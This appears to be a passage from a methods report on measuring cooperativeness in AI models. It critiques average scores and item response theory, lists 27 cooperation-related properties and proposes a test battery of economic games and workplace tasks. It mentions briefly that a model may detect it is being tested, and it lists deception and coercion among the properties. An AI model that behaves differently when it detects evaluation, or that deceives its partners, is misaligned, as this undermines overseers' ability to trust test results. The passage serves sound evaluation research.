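An average score depends on which items are in the test. Voudouris and colleagues imagine judging the temperature of tea with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and two hands that may flinch. If five react, the tea scores 62.5%. That score rises with the real temperature, but a different set of indicators could give the same tea a different score.

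Cooperation rates have the same weakness. Suppose a tester sets the reward for betrayal at five levels, from low to high. One model cooperates in 100, 90, 50, 10 and 0 per cent of games, and another cooperates in 50 per cent at every level. Both average 50 per cent, so the average doesn't show that the first model would be a very good partner in a job where the reward for betrayal is small and a very bad one where it is large.

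Item response theory improves on averages by estimating the difficulty b of each item as well as the level θ of each AI model. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is the capability curve σ(a(θ − b)) with a set to 1. An AI model then succeeds half the time when its level equals an item's difficulty, and 73 per cent of the time when its level is one unit higher.

Voudouris and colleagues object that researchers usually estimate b from the same answers as θ. For cooperation, a "difficult" game is then just one in which few models cooperate. The others may defect because the game rewards betrayal heavily or because the prompt contains a competitive sentence. The value of b would be the same either way, so a tester couldn't use it to predict how models will behave in a new game.

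Their other objection is that a system's score depends on which other systems took the test. This is less convincing for the Rasch model, because when that model fits the data, the difference between two systems' scores stays the same, apart from chance, whichever other systems take the test. A tester can also fix the item difficulties and use them to score later systems. But the Rasch model may well not fit. It assumes one underlying trait, and a single factor described eight safety benchmarks badly.

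As Voudouris and colleagues say, the criticism doesn't apply to item response theory when a theory sets the item difficulties in advance. Propensity scales come close to meeting that condition, since a rubric sets an item's limits before any model answers it. The agreement between the three papers isn't independent support, though, because José Hernández-Orallo is an author of all of them.

Cooperation is a good candidate for this kind of measurement because game theory already suggests what to vary: the reward for betrayal, the chance of meeting again, the partner's past behaviour, and who is watching. Other tendencies are harder to measure. In their illustration of how to measure honesty, for example, Voudouris and colleagues propose recording whether a model gives forbidden advice, which is closer to obedience or safety.

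However, testing five levels of each of three causes takes 125 combinations for a single game, and a model that responds sensibly in that game may not do so in others. A short test can use the same idea with only two levels of one or two causes, as long as it includes several games.

### Measuring the parts of cooperation

The most radical proposal is to stop using dilemmas as the main test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons. Standard games are too simple to generalise from, while complex ones measure reasoning ability along with cooperativeness. Models react to irrelevant details of framing, and their training data probably covers the famous games. Models that pursue goals poorly may cooperate by mistake, which would be falsely reassuring. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested.

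The proposal is to measure the separate properties that make cooperation succeed or fail. Researchers at a workshop listed 27 of these properties, in five clusters.

| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
| Motives | Whose interests the agent serves, altruism, wanting to be ahead of others, impartiality between partners, patience |
| Understanding itself and others | Theory of mind, judging who is trustworthy, self-knowledge, assumptions about strangers |
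| Communication and commitment | Sharing or protecting information, credibility, keeping commitments, persuasion, coercion, deception |
| Norms | Concern for reputation, recognising norms, following them, punishing violations, proposing institutions |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, consistency, rational choice, finding equilibria, seeking Pareto improvements, judging coalitions, resisting exploitation |

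A property on this list can be desirable or undesirable, depending on the agent's other properties and on what people use the agent for. An agent that is good at persuasion, for instance, may use that skill to settle disputes or to cheat its partners.

The approach requires evidence of how a property affects interactions between agents and of how much of that property a particular model has. On the first, the Foundation cites one result, in which agents that asked themselves what would happen if everybody acted as they did managed a shared resource more sustainably. There is little comparable evidence for most properties on the list, and in Kumar and colleagues' research project, telling agents to think about what others believed made little difference to their reports.

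The proposal avoids only some of the problems with games. A tester can study a single property in many different tasks, which are often easier to disguise than a prisoner's dilemma. But a model that reacts to irrelevant wording in a game will probably also react to it in a test of promise-keeping. Accidental cooperation is also less of a worry with recent models, most of which defected consistently in the single-round games of *CoopEval*.

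The Foundation's own main concern is how much the results depend on exactly how each property is defined. If researchers leave out or misunderstand an important property, earlier work might become obsolete. The Foundation therefore keeps simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with given properties behave as predicted. Covering every property would also make a short test too long, since even four tasks for each of the 27 would make 108. A short test can still include a few properties that most games leave out, such as whether an agent resists exploitation and keeps a promise to its own disadvantage.

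### A worked specification

The following design samples five behaviours, each with one abstract game and one workplace task that has the same payoffs.

| Behaviour | Abstract game | Workplace task | Cooperative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | Public goods game | Paying credits towards a tool that all teams use | Larger number |
| Restraint | Common-pool game | Drawing on a shared computing budget | Smaller number |
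| Trusting | Trust game, as sender | Lending credits to a team that may keep the profit | Larger number |
| Returning | Trust game, as receiver | Repaying that team after promising to do so | Larger number |
| Giving | Dictator game | Spending credits to fix a stranger's fault | Larger number |

Using two formats helps separate cooperation from skill at one kind of question. The tester has to check that each workplace story has the intended payoffs, since both people and machines often get this wrong. A model that habitually writes large numbers would look cooperative in four of the five rows, so in half of the tasks the tester should ask how much the model keeps instead of how much it gives. Each task should include an option that is bad for everyone, to catch misunderstandings.

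The total score should leave out punishing others and refusing unfair offers, because neither is clearly linked to cooperation in people or models. A repeated prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners is worth adding as a separate measure of how easily others can exploit the model. One partner should defect and later return to cooperating, to test whether the model then cooperates with it again.

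Two causes are worth varying in every task but one: the temptation to act selfishly (low or high) and whether the players will meet again, which makes four conditions. The exception is giving to a stranger who can never respond, which should stay a one-off.

Each task should also come in three wordings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when the instructions used moral language than when they used standard game-theory language or language about risk. Changing the format of the game history had a much smaller effect on cooperation, mostly under 10 percentage points, so a short test can keep that format fixed and vary the instructions instead. Payoffs should be ordinary whole numbers, because tiny fractions made some models behave very differently.

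With three runs of each version, five behaviours, two tasks, four conditions and three wordings come to 360 trials per model, or 324 if giving stays a one-off. To see what this buys, split the invented game variance of 0.4 into 0.25 for differences between behaviours and 0.15 for differences between games that test the same behaviour. Under one condition, the reliability of the score for a single behaviour is then

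(0.3 + 0.25) / (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.15/2 + 0.2/6 + 0.1/18) ≈ 0.83.

For each behaviour, four different tasks, each in one wording and run once, would do equally well with 4 trials instead of 18. Testers who can write additional valid tasks should do so before adding runs. A few repeat runs still help to find models that behave differently from one run to the next.

The test should also include three short checks. Questions about the payoffs show whether the model understands the rules. Asking it to choose a number that affects nobody shows whether it habitually picks large or small ones. Benchmarks of general ability, preferably including tool use, help show whether the cooperation scores measure anything beyond that ability.

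### What to report

The main result should be a separate score for each of the five behaviours under each condition, with an interval around every score. For example, a hypothetical model might contribute 70 per cent of its credits when temptation is low (interval 58 to 82) and 35 per cent when it is high (21 to 49), but return about half of what it receives in both cases. A single average of about 50 would hide the drop in contributions, which is the difference that matters most to someone choosing a partner.

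How wide the intervals should be depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between how well a model does on a fixed set of questions and how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate has to account for chance in which questions were included in the test. For cooperativeness, testers almost always want the second, because they want to know how an agent will behave beyond the particular games in the test. NIST used statistical modeling methods to estimate it more precisely for 22 language models on three benchmarks, but those methods need extra assumptions, which are hard to check with only ten tasks.

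The report should also give the exact model version, the date, the full system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the score still applies after an update or in a product with different instructions.

A short test should report refusals and unreadable answers on a separate line of the results. In Hung's study, Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63.3 per cent of questions and refused 18.4 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question. Across the eight models, 92.3 per cent of answers were usable in one format and 71.9 per cent in another. A tester who drops refusals without reporting them may compare models on different questions, or exclude the models that behave most unusually.

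### When a single score is defensible

A company may not need to know whether cooperativeness is one trait. If its agents will mostly share a computing budget and occasionally lend each other credits, it can give the restraint score more weight than the trusting score and add the two. The total is a defensible summary of how well a model suits that job, as long as the company chooses the weights before seeing the results and doesn't present the total as a measure of the model's general disposition.

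Calling cooperativeness a general disposition requires evidence that it is a single, stable trait. One factor would have to explain scores across many model families after accounting for ability and test format, and models would have to rank in roughly the same order when conditions change. The score would also have to predict cooperation in tasks outside the test better than ability alone does.

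Even a score that passes these checks could only tell a very cooperative model from a very uncooperative one, and couldn't reliably rank models that are close together. With the invented variances from the start and ten games played once each, the error in a model's score has a variance of 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. The error in the difference between two models has a variance of 0.14, so their scores have to differ by 1.96 × √0.14, or about 0.73, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If general cooperativeness follows a bell curve, about a third of all pairs of models truly differ by that much. With twenty games, a smaller difference is enough, and the share rises to about half.
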